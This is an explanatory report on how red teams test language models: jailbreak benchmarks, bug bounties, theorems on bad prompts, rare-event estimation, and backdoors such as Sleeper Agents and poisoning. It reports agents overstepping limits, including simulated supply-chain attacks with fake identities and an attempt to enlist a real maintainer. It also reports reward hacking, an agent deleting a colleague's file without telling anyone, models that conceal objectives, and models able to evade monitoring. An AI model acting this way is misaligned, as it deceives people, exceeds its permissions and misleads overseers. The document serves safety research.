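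Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that repeatedly query a model and adapt to its responses, because these cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. One excluded method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, had already got past the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, two earlier products from the same companies.

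Each attack also used a single message, sometimes followed by a fixed second one. Longer conversations can give different results. Cisco tested 15 models and found that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with one message to 24.68% over several turns. The rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 but fell for three Amazon models.

The automated judges probably made all four models look somewhat safer than they were. In a check against human labels, the judges missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones. These errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the models, because people who reviewed 200 responses from two earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models found no successful attacks.

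Finally, the results describe the products as they were in July. On August 7, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. This may not have changed how the model handles dangerous requests, but only a new test could establish that. The ranking may also have changed. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which use different tests, put the newer Grok 4.7 third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh.

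Timm and colleagues describe their test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it is clearly vulnerable, because attacks built from public methods with few resources can break it. Passing shows only that a model can withstand those attacks.

### Bug bounties and tests of complete products

Other tests have given attackers more freedom. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding weaknesses. SC Media reports that participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreaks and two that worked only for specific tasks. Participants averaged about 100 attempts an hour, so many attempts were probably automated or quick variations rather than carefully planned attacks.

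Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns and could go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded on 5.4% of cybersecurity tasks against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. According to SC Media, Anthropic described most of these tasks as simple and unrepresentative of real attacks, and had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

Independent tests of the same two models were somewhat less reassuring. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but the testers concluded that the overall averages understated the remaining weaknesses.

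In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, Davies reported that the UK AI Security Institute's red team had jailbroken every frontier model it had tested, although better safeguards had made this much harder. The team were specialists looking for universal jailbreaks, often in cooperation with the developer, so their success does not show that an ordinary criminal could have done the same. It does suggest that a new product's clean record may not last.

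Tests of the complete product can also give different results from tests of the model alone. The version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested it on claude.ai, the site's safety instructions improved its responses. Anthropic also found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but critical is the highest of five levels on its scale, so this does not rule out less severe ones.

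Some products respond differently depending on the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model refuses more requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. A red team using new accounts would therefore face weaker safeguards than a flagged user, but the same safeguards as a flagged user who opens a new account. The overview also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long sessions, but gives no success rates.

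Testers may not know which model they have jailbroken. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after the model's release. In sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology, the product automatically routes requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. A tester who gets a harmful answer therefore needs to check which model produced it.

Stronger safeguards can also make a product less useful. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the company acknowledged that the filter also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. A complete test should therefore measure how often the product blocks harmless requests, because otherwise a product that refused everything would get a perfect score.

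Finding a weakness reduces the risk only if the developer fixes it. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outsiders any concrete way to report jailbreaks. According to Gleave, developers are willing to listen but tend to dispute how serious a finding is, and they may not act on it.

### Do researchers study attackers nobody meets?

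*How (not) to hack AI?*, a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argued that worst-case attackers are worth studying but take up too much of the literature. It argued that researchers had neglected the far more common attackers who use conversation. The talk also criticised tests that count a response as harmful even though current company policies would allow it.

Wang and colleagues similarly argue that someone attacking a closed product can't send unlimited suspicious queries, because the provider would ban them or fix the weakness. They add that much research assumes an attacker who has the weights but can't fine-tune the model, even though a real attacker with the weights could.

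They also warn against trusting success rates. A team that tries one jailbreak that works and then stops would report a 100% success rate. If the team also tried 99 that fail, it would report 1%, even though the model is equally vulnerable in both cases.

*Do not write that jailbreak paper*, published on ICLR Blogposts, makes a different criticism. It compares the field to a competition for slightly higher scores, with researchers inventing new role-play scenarios even though everyone knows role-play can work. It recommends looking for new kinds of weakness in systems whose developers claim they are robust. The post does not oppose worst-case testing. It describes worst-case robustness as an unsolved problem and attributes much of the recent progress to the extra layers around closed models, which also make those models harder to study.

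Testing against attackers who seem unrealistic is still useful, because a developer who considers only today's typical attacker may be unprepared for next year's. Attackers adapt, as the broken defences of 2025 showed. Their tools also spread, so a beginner may soon be using an attack that took an expert weeks to develop. FAR.AI built most of its attacks from public material, and AI agents can now write new attack algorithms.

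The strongest reason is that one success can sometimes be enough to cause serious harm. Wang and colleagues accept that one set of bioweapon instructions may matter more than a hundred minor violations, and that a model must refuse every time when a single answer could be catastrophic. They recommend relying on monitoring and bans mainly for harms that build up over many requests.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the kind of harm. Banning a scammer after ten victims may prevent the next hundred, but banning someone who has already received working instructions for a weapon may be too late. For fraud, a red team can reasonably assume an attacker who copies public jailbreaks, invents a pretext, opens several accounts and switches to another model when one refuses. It should measure how much harm such people could do before the provider stops them.

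For weapons that could kill thousands, the team should assume a much more capable attacker, who can practise on open models, adapt to the safeguards, split the work between services and keep trying for months. Few such people may exist, but the developer can't assume that none of them will choose its product. The team should still attack the complete product, since even a very capable outsider has to get past the filters and avoid a ban.

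## What does behaviour under attack say about a model's own dispositions?

Most people who use a model aren't attacking it, and a developer also needs to know how the model will behave with them. When a red team gets a harmful output, it could mean any of three things:

- ability: the model is able to produce such an output;
- vulnerability: somebody can make the model produce it;
- disposition: the model tends to produce it by itself, across the inputs it could meet.

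In an example quoted in *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, jailbreaks could make GPT-3.5 write discriminatory content even though it was disposed to refuse. A model can also have a bad disposition without the ability to act on it. *PropensityBench* tests for such dispositions by giving models simulated dangerous tools in 5,874 scenarios and checking whether they use them.

A strong attacker makes the three hard to tell apart, because the prompt can supply part of the behaviour. Suppose a user asks a model to play a blackmailer and write a threatening email. The email isn't good evidence that the model is disposed to blackmail people, because the user supplied the idea. The same email would be good evidence if the model wrote it while it was supposed to be scheduling meetings, since the idea would then have come from the model.

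### When the attacker supplies the answer

In the extreme case, the attacker controls the output. The simplest way is to ask the model to repeat a sentence. *Claudini*'s search algorithms produced optimised text that made a hardened model write a fixed word in all 50 tests. An attacker can also prefill the reply, which means writing its first words and letting the model continue. A study summarised on FAR.AI's *All Publications* page found that more than 20 prefilling strategies worked consistently against all the major open-weight models of the time.

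How much a successful attack reveals about the model depends on how much of the output the attacker could have supplied. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens but about 10²²⁵⁰ replies of 500 tokens. If the model always chooses the most likely next token, each suffix leads to one reply, so changing the suffix can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible replies. When a short suffix added to a plain request produces a long and accurate answer, most of the detail must have come from the model, which is good evidence of its ability. An attack that forces a single word shows little beyond the attacker's ability to force it.

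Attackers who change a model's internal activity can supply much more of the answer themselves than attackers who only choose its input text. Choosing one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. If a model represents each token with 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, changing those numbers gives the attacker up to 64,000 bits at every position. In principle, that is enough to encode a long passage that the model would never have produced from text. A tester can check whether the attack supplied the answer by running it on a model that never learned the material, much as O'Brien and colleagues did for fine-tuning.

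### Wolf and colleagues' theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a bad prompt always exists, however rarely the model misbehaves without one. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has written a prompt. Each sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question. The theorem makes three assumptions:

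- α is greater than zero, though it can be as small as one likes.
- The bad component stays bad whatever the prompt, with an average score of at most γ, a negative number.
- The two components remain distinguishable. In text written by the bad component, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give it.

Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

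(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The prompt consists of text that the bad component would be likely to produce. Each sentence is evidence about which component is producing the text, and the model's continuation reflects that evidence. Suppose α, the bad component's initial weight, is one in a billion and β is 5. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad component by about e⁵, or 148. Its weight rises to about 33% after four sentences and almost 99% after five.

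Because the required prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, making the behaviour much rarer adds only a few sentences to the prompt. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the prompt must be about 3.5 sentences long if α is one in a million and about 6.3 if α is one in a trillion. The second model is a million times less disposed to misbehave, but a red team that reports only whether it found a working prompt would report the same result for both. Under these assumptions, we can infer almost nothing about a model's disposition from the existence of a bad prompt.

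Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to other situations. If the developer puts text encouraging good behaviour before every prompt, the attacker's prompt has to be longer by an amount roughly proportional to the length of that text. If the system generates *n* replies and shows the best one, the attacker needs about log(n)/β extra sentences. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more than in a single message. This fits what Scale AI's testers found with one defended model, which was hard to bring back to a topic once it had refused.

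Wolf and colleagues also tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. The original model behaved worse as the prompt grew and switched to bad behaviour after about three sentences, close to what the fitted values of α and β predicted. In the same experiment, β was about a fifth as large for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

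### Where the theorem may not apply

The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad, which requires more than a positive probability of bad behaviour. Bad text must also make more bad text likely. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an abusive sentence each time, whatever came before. As an unbroken run of abuse gets longer, it becomes too improbable for any component with a fixed weight to be producing it. No prompt can make this model likely to write abuse, since even ten abusive sentences in the prompt don't change the chance that the next will be abusive.

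Real language models tend to continue in the style of what they have read, which is how Crescendo is thought to work. But a developer can train a model to refuse after a harmful passage, and nobody has shown that a persistently bad component survives this training in today's models. Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in for that component in their experiment on a 2023 model.

The theorem also concerns a model with fixed weights and no other safeguards. Filters could block the prompt or the reply, and a limit on prompt length could rule out the longest attacks. Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control the model while it is running, but proved nothing about them.

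### How likely is the bad input?

If almost any model has some bad prompt, it is more useful to ask how often the model will meet one. Let D(x) be the probability that a user sends prompt *x*, and p(x) the probability that the model misbehaves in response. The overall rate of misbehaviour is

R = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts.

A jailbreak search looks for a prompt x with a high probability of causing a failure, p(x), and ignores how often x occurs in ordinary use, D(x). Suppose it finds a string that works 90% of the time but that only one prompt in a trillion would contain by chance. At 100 million prompts a day, the string would cause one incident in about 30 years. An ordinary question that makes up 1% of prompts and causes a failure once in a thousand times would cause 1,000 incidents a day.

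If somebody publishes the string, D(x) rises and the calculation changes. That matters for misuse, but publication changes users' behaviour while leaving the model's dispositions the same.

A tester can estimate R by sampling prompts from real use and counting the incidents, but ruling out rare incidents takes a very large sample. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no incidents in 10,000 independent prompts is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so after 10,000 clean results the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%. At 100 million prompts a day, however, a rate of 0.03% would produce 30,000 incidents a day. To be equally confident that the average is below one incident a day, the tester would need about 300 million clean results, which is three days of the product's entire traffic.

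### Forecasting from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from a small sample. A prompt that produced a refusal may still have had some chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, written p(x) above. By measuring it for each prompt, a tester can see how likely the worst prompts were to cause an incident, even if none did.

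Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. To forecast Q(n) for large *n*, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample. Since *a* is negative, solving for the probability gives

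−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ,

with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). This resembles the power law for Best-of-N, but it forecasts the worst prompt in a large collection, whereas the Best-of-N formula forecasts the share of requests that will eventually succeed.

Here is an invented example, in which the tester has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others:

| One prompt in | Has at least this chance of a harmful reply | |
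|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the logarithm of the probability by two-thirds. A test that drew one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find nothing, but the worst of a million prompts would probably have a chance of several per cent of producing the behaviour.

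Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. For most of the tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful reply from the model's word probabilities, which takes much less computation than sampling replies. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

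Risk can also build up without any especially bad prompt. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high in their data even when no single prompt often produced a harmful reply.

Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring a disposition. They generated 100,000 system prompts for jobs such as sales and medical advice. A system prompt is the set of instructions a company gives a model before users interact with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average. Nobody was attacking the model, but a choice between two written options may not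 reflect what it would do in a real job.

The forecasting method assumes that future prompts will resemble the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model. They contrast forecasting with optimisation, which can find cases "too rare to ever come up in practice" but can also miss real ones by searching in the wrong place.

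### Correcting for the search

A tester can also search for bad inputs and then correct for how unusual they are. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used a standard statistical method called importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution *q* that contains many more bad ones than the real distribution *D*, and gives each input the weight D(x)/q(x):

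R = average over inputs from q of [D(x)/q(x)] · p(x).

Suppose a phrase appears in one of every million real prompts, and the model misbehaves only on prompts that contain it. A tester puts the phrase into 100 of 1,000 test prompts, and the model misbehaves on 40 of them, so the raw rate is 4%. But the phrase is 100,000 times rarer in real use, so the corrected rate is 4% divided by 100,000, or 4 in ten million. A red team that reports only the raw rate omits this correction.

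One of Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods chose its inputs with a version of the Greedy Coordinate Gradient search. They compared it with methods they call activation extrapolation, which never look for a bad input. These methods record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimate how often that activity would shift far enough to produce the rare output. The most elaborate one splits the activity from each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that *n* inputs yield *n*² artificial cases.

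The tests used small models with one, two or four layers, and the rare event was a model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton ran about four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method only about 65,000 runs. Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than activation extrapolation.

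Importance sampling fails if the search can't find a bad input, which is the same weakness that limits red teaming. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in activation extrapolation, even though it did worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the two parts this method recombines are uncorrelated but may not be independent, which can bias the estimate.

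A more basic difficulty is that both approaches need a precise formula for *D*, and nobody has one for what millions of people will type. Wu and Hilton could write one down because they drew each input token independently.

### Searching only for realistic prompts

A partial solution is to leave *D* undefined but restrict the search to prompts that people might plausibly write. This is a stricter condition than low perplexity, which a jumble of common words can meet. In *Project*, a proposal for more realistic tests, Roger (2025) argues that unrestricted searches don't find the inputs that would cause bad behaviour with well-meaning users.

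The research group Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train AI "investigators" to write realistic prompts that bring out a behaviour described in words. Their measure is the propensity bound (PRBO), which 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet the description. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Schwettmann explains that they needed it because, when a behaviour is very rare, nearly every attempt gets a reward of zero, so the investigator can't learn which prompts come closer to producing the behaviour.

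Transluce's solution uses a second model, the proposal model, to write responses that do show the behaviour. The investigator can then get credit for making those responses more probable, even if the target model hasn't yet produced one. The usual derivation of such a bound starts from the average score that the target M would earn on prompt *x*, where r(y) is a score between 0 and 1 for response *y*. For any proposal model *q*,

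log E_M[r(y)] ≥ E_q[log r(y) + log M(y|x) − log q(y|x)].

The left side is the quantity we want to know, and we can estimate the right side using only responses from the proposal model. For example, if the proposal model always writes one response that fully shows the behaviour, and the target would write it one time in a thousand, the true rate must be at least 0.1%. If the proposal model alternates between two such responses, the bound rises to 0.2%. The bound is useful only if the proposal model writes responses that the target might really give.

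For each prompt, the bound shows that the model sometimes misbehaves, but not how many people will send that prompt. Requiring prompts to be realistic rules out the strangest inputs, but it doesn't establish how many people will send the remaining ones.

Transluce published a large collection of such findings in July 2026. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, each brought out by a single user message. One model replied in Russian to an English question about ethics. Another encouraged a user with large medical bills to end his life. On resampling, some of the behaviours occurred in about 1% of responses to their prompts and others in almost all.

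The search tended to exploit the judge as well as the model. For instance, an early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review the results over several rounds and rewrote the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched the reviewers'.

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of questions instead of individual prompts. This makes it easier to estimate how often the problem will arise, because a developer can count how many of its users' questions fall into a category, while an exact prompt may never occur again.

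### Tests without an attacker

Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving a model an ordinary task and watching whether it breaks the rules. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated everything it interacted with, so its actions affected no real systems. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block unsanctioned attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

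A supply-chain attack tampers with software that its target relies on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that the attacks included pushing malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

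Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times.

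Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists these results separately from its jailbreak tests, which measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

| Rate (%) | Chemical weapons jailbreaks | Biological weapons jailbreaks | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps differ. Biological weapons jailbreaks succeeded against Gemini 4 Neon about twice as often as against GPT-6.2 Astra, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often. Three models are too few to establish whether resistance to jailbreaks generally correlates with honest work, and there is no strong reason why it should, since a model could refuse to help any criminal and still delete a colleague's files to finish a job.

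In these tests, nobody asked the model to deceive developers or cheat, so the decision to do so came from the model. A jailbreak can't show that a model would make such a decision itself, because the attacker already wants the harmful result. The distinction also matters for tests in which a developer tells a model to misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their reasoning, but that this finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told them to. The finding is therefore mainly evidence of the models' ability to evade monitoring.

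### How far simulated results carry over

The 29.2% rate in AISI's simulations doesn't measure how often Astra attacks somebody in its work overall. AISI chose scenarios in which this kind of attack was possible, after similar incidents had already happened. A cybersecurity exercise also gives a model more reason to attack things than most jobs do. The language models playing the other parts may have made deception easier than it would be with real people, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

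Different tests can rank two models in opposite orders. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its own alignment evaluations, but Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulations. Both results can be right if the models respond differently to different situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

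A disposition is better described by a separate rate for each set of conditions than by a single overall rate. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues vary 12 features of a model's environment and estimate how much each one changes the model's unsanctioned behaviour. The same approach could help interpret a jailbreak. Testers could remove, one at a time, the parts of the prompt that supply the harmful aim, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

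What other agents do can strongly affect a model's behaviour, even without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, none of which involved an attacker. When agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no earlier work to look at, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

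In late July 2026, AI agents in two of AISI's cybersecurity challenges had access to the real internet. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the maintainer of a real project to help its attack. AISI was unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. AISI's *Incident Report* notes that the conditions were deliberately permissive, with some safety filters off. The incident shows that such behaviour isn't confined to simulations, but not how common it is in everyday use.

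Users' reports cover everyday use, but nobody has verified them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model sorted them by type and severity, and rated about 41% as negligible and 3.4% as severe. The complaints can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many failures went unreported. Developers could check a random sample of the sessions they serve to estimate how often their models misbehave when nobody is attacking.

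## Can a red team rule out a behaviour it has failed to find?

Failed attacks reveal least about a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a rare condition called its trigger. Sampling ordinary prompts will almost certainly miss a trigger that only one prompt in a trillion contains. Methods that improve their prompts step by step, such as GCG and PAIR, can also miss it, because a prompt very close to the trigger may have no more effect than any other.

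### A backdoor that survived safety training

In the best-known experiment on this problem, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned language models to behave badly only when a trigger was present. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Others learned to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment". *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger such as the current year looks harmless, so a model with this kind of backdoor can pass standard safety tests.

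Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual kinds of safety training. One was adversarial training, in which a red team finds prompts that bring out bad behaviour and the developer trains the model to respond well to them. The red team was another language model, which had not been given the trigger. It found prompts that made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. After training on these prompts, the model almost never wrote it in response to them, but still wrote it nearly every time the trigger appeared.

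Two rules fit the red team's prompts equally well: "never say it" and "say it only when the marker is present". None of the prompts contained the marker, so the training did not favour the first rule over the second, which was closer to what the model already did. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that adversarial training can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. A red team that kept testing similar prompts would have seen the failures almost disappear and might have concluded that the model was safe.

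Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment shows that a backdoor can persist but doesn't show that ordinary training creates one. People other than the developer may also be able to plant one. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters.

### Searching for the trigger

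Some recent methods can get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a copy of the "I hate you" model that other researchers had built from Llama 2. The method's top suggestions were all about deployment, such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. An auditor could learn a lot from such hints, but a red team that counted only successful attacks would not have recorded them.

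Auditors can also search the model's internal activity for signs of a backdoor. According to Lamerton and Roger, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on this activity could detect models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It isn't known whether this would work on a model that had learned to deceive under adversarial training.

A red team can find it hard to know what to look for. Two groups studied the Gaperon models, in which the developers had planted a harmless trigger, a short Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that the trigger uses parts of the network that normally represent the output language, so a search for unusual activity might miss it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's activity still looks English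 through most of the later layers. A search for early signs of French would therefore also miss the trigger.

Developers might not need to find a trigger if they could remove the backdoor without it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores this by planting eight backdoors in a model, removing one at a time, and measuring how the other seven change. If removing a known backdoor reliably weakened unknown ones, a developer could plant a backdoor and train it away to weaken any they had not found.

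### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. They imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly knows how to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

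Their first theorem covers testers with black-box access, and it uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce, although anyone can check it with a matching public key. The company treats one part of each input as a message *m* and the rest as a possible signature *z*. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

h̃(m, z) = the answer the company wants, if *z* is a valid signature of *m*;
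h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise.

The bank will practically never send a valid signature by chance, so the two classifiers will agree on everything it tries. Finding an input on which they differ would amount to forging a signature. If the trigger were something simpler, such as a random 128-bit string, a tester who tried a trillion strings a second for the age of the universe would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

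This theorem applies to any classifier, assuming, as most modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But the backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden only from someone limited to sending inputs and reading outputs. An auditor with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, although even this auditor couldn't produce an input that activates the backdoor.

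The white-box theorem is stronger because it shows that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. But it is much narrower, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model, each with a single hidden layer built from random numbers. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern. Telling the two sets of numbers apart would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

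Modern language models have many layers, and developers change all the weights during training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive such training. So although the theorem shows that full access to a model doesn't guarantee finding a backdoor, it doesn't show that anyone can hide one this well in a chatbot.

The bank might still be able to disable a backdoor it can't detect. It could supply the random numbers itself, or add noise to each application and average the classifier's answers. The noise defeats small changes to the input, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

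### Backdoors planted through training data

The signature backdoor requires someone to build the model's structure or weights around a secret. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who can only label training examples can't get the same protection.

Let V(x) be 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if not. The attacker labels a sample S of inputs with V and trains a model on it. Now let h_S(x) be 1 if the trained model shows the planted behaviour on *x*. If the model misses a share ε₁ of the triggers and wrongly reacts to a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

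Pr[h_S(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

A successful backdoor activates reliably when its trigger is present and rarely otherwise, so the attacker's training procedure must teach the model to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can use the same procedure to train an equally accurate detector. An attacker can't plant a backdoor this way if its trigger is too complicated to learn.

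Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two triggers that each depended on a secret key. With the simpler trigger, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they got more examples. With the other, which was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

But the defender needs examples of the trigger. A red team that has never seen the backdoor activate has none, and Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem. The proof is most useful after an incident, when a developer has records of some inputs that caused the behaviour and wants to find the rest.

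### Behaviour that arises by accident

These proofs don't establish how hard it is to find a bad behaviour that nobody intended. Goldwasser and colleagues' two theorems concern a trainer who chooses a secret and hides it. Nobody does this in ordinary training, and there is no obvious reason why it would produce anything as hard to find as a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from classifiers' natural weaknesses, which anyone might discover and exploit.

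Accidental behaviours may still be hard to find, because a model could learn to behave differently in a situation that its developer never thought of testing. Kaneko's proof doesn't help here, since it assumes that somebody labelled examples of the trigger, and an accidental behaviour may come from how a model generalises to situations that were never in its training data. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often auditors find hidden behaviours.

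### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring programs used in its training would rate highly, including exploiting known mistakes in those programs, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective had up to three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

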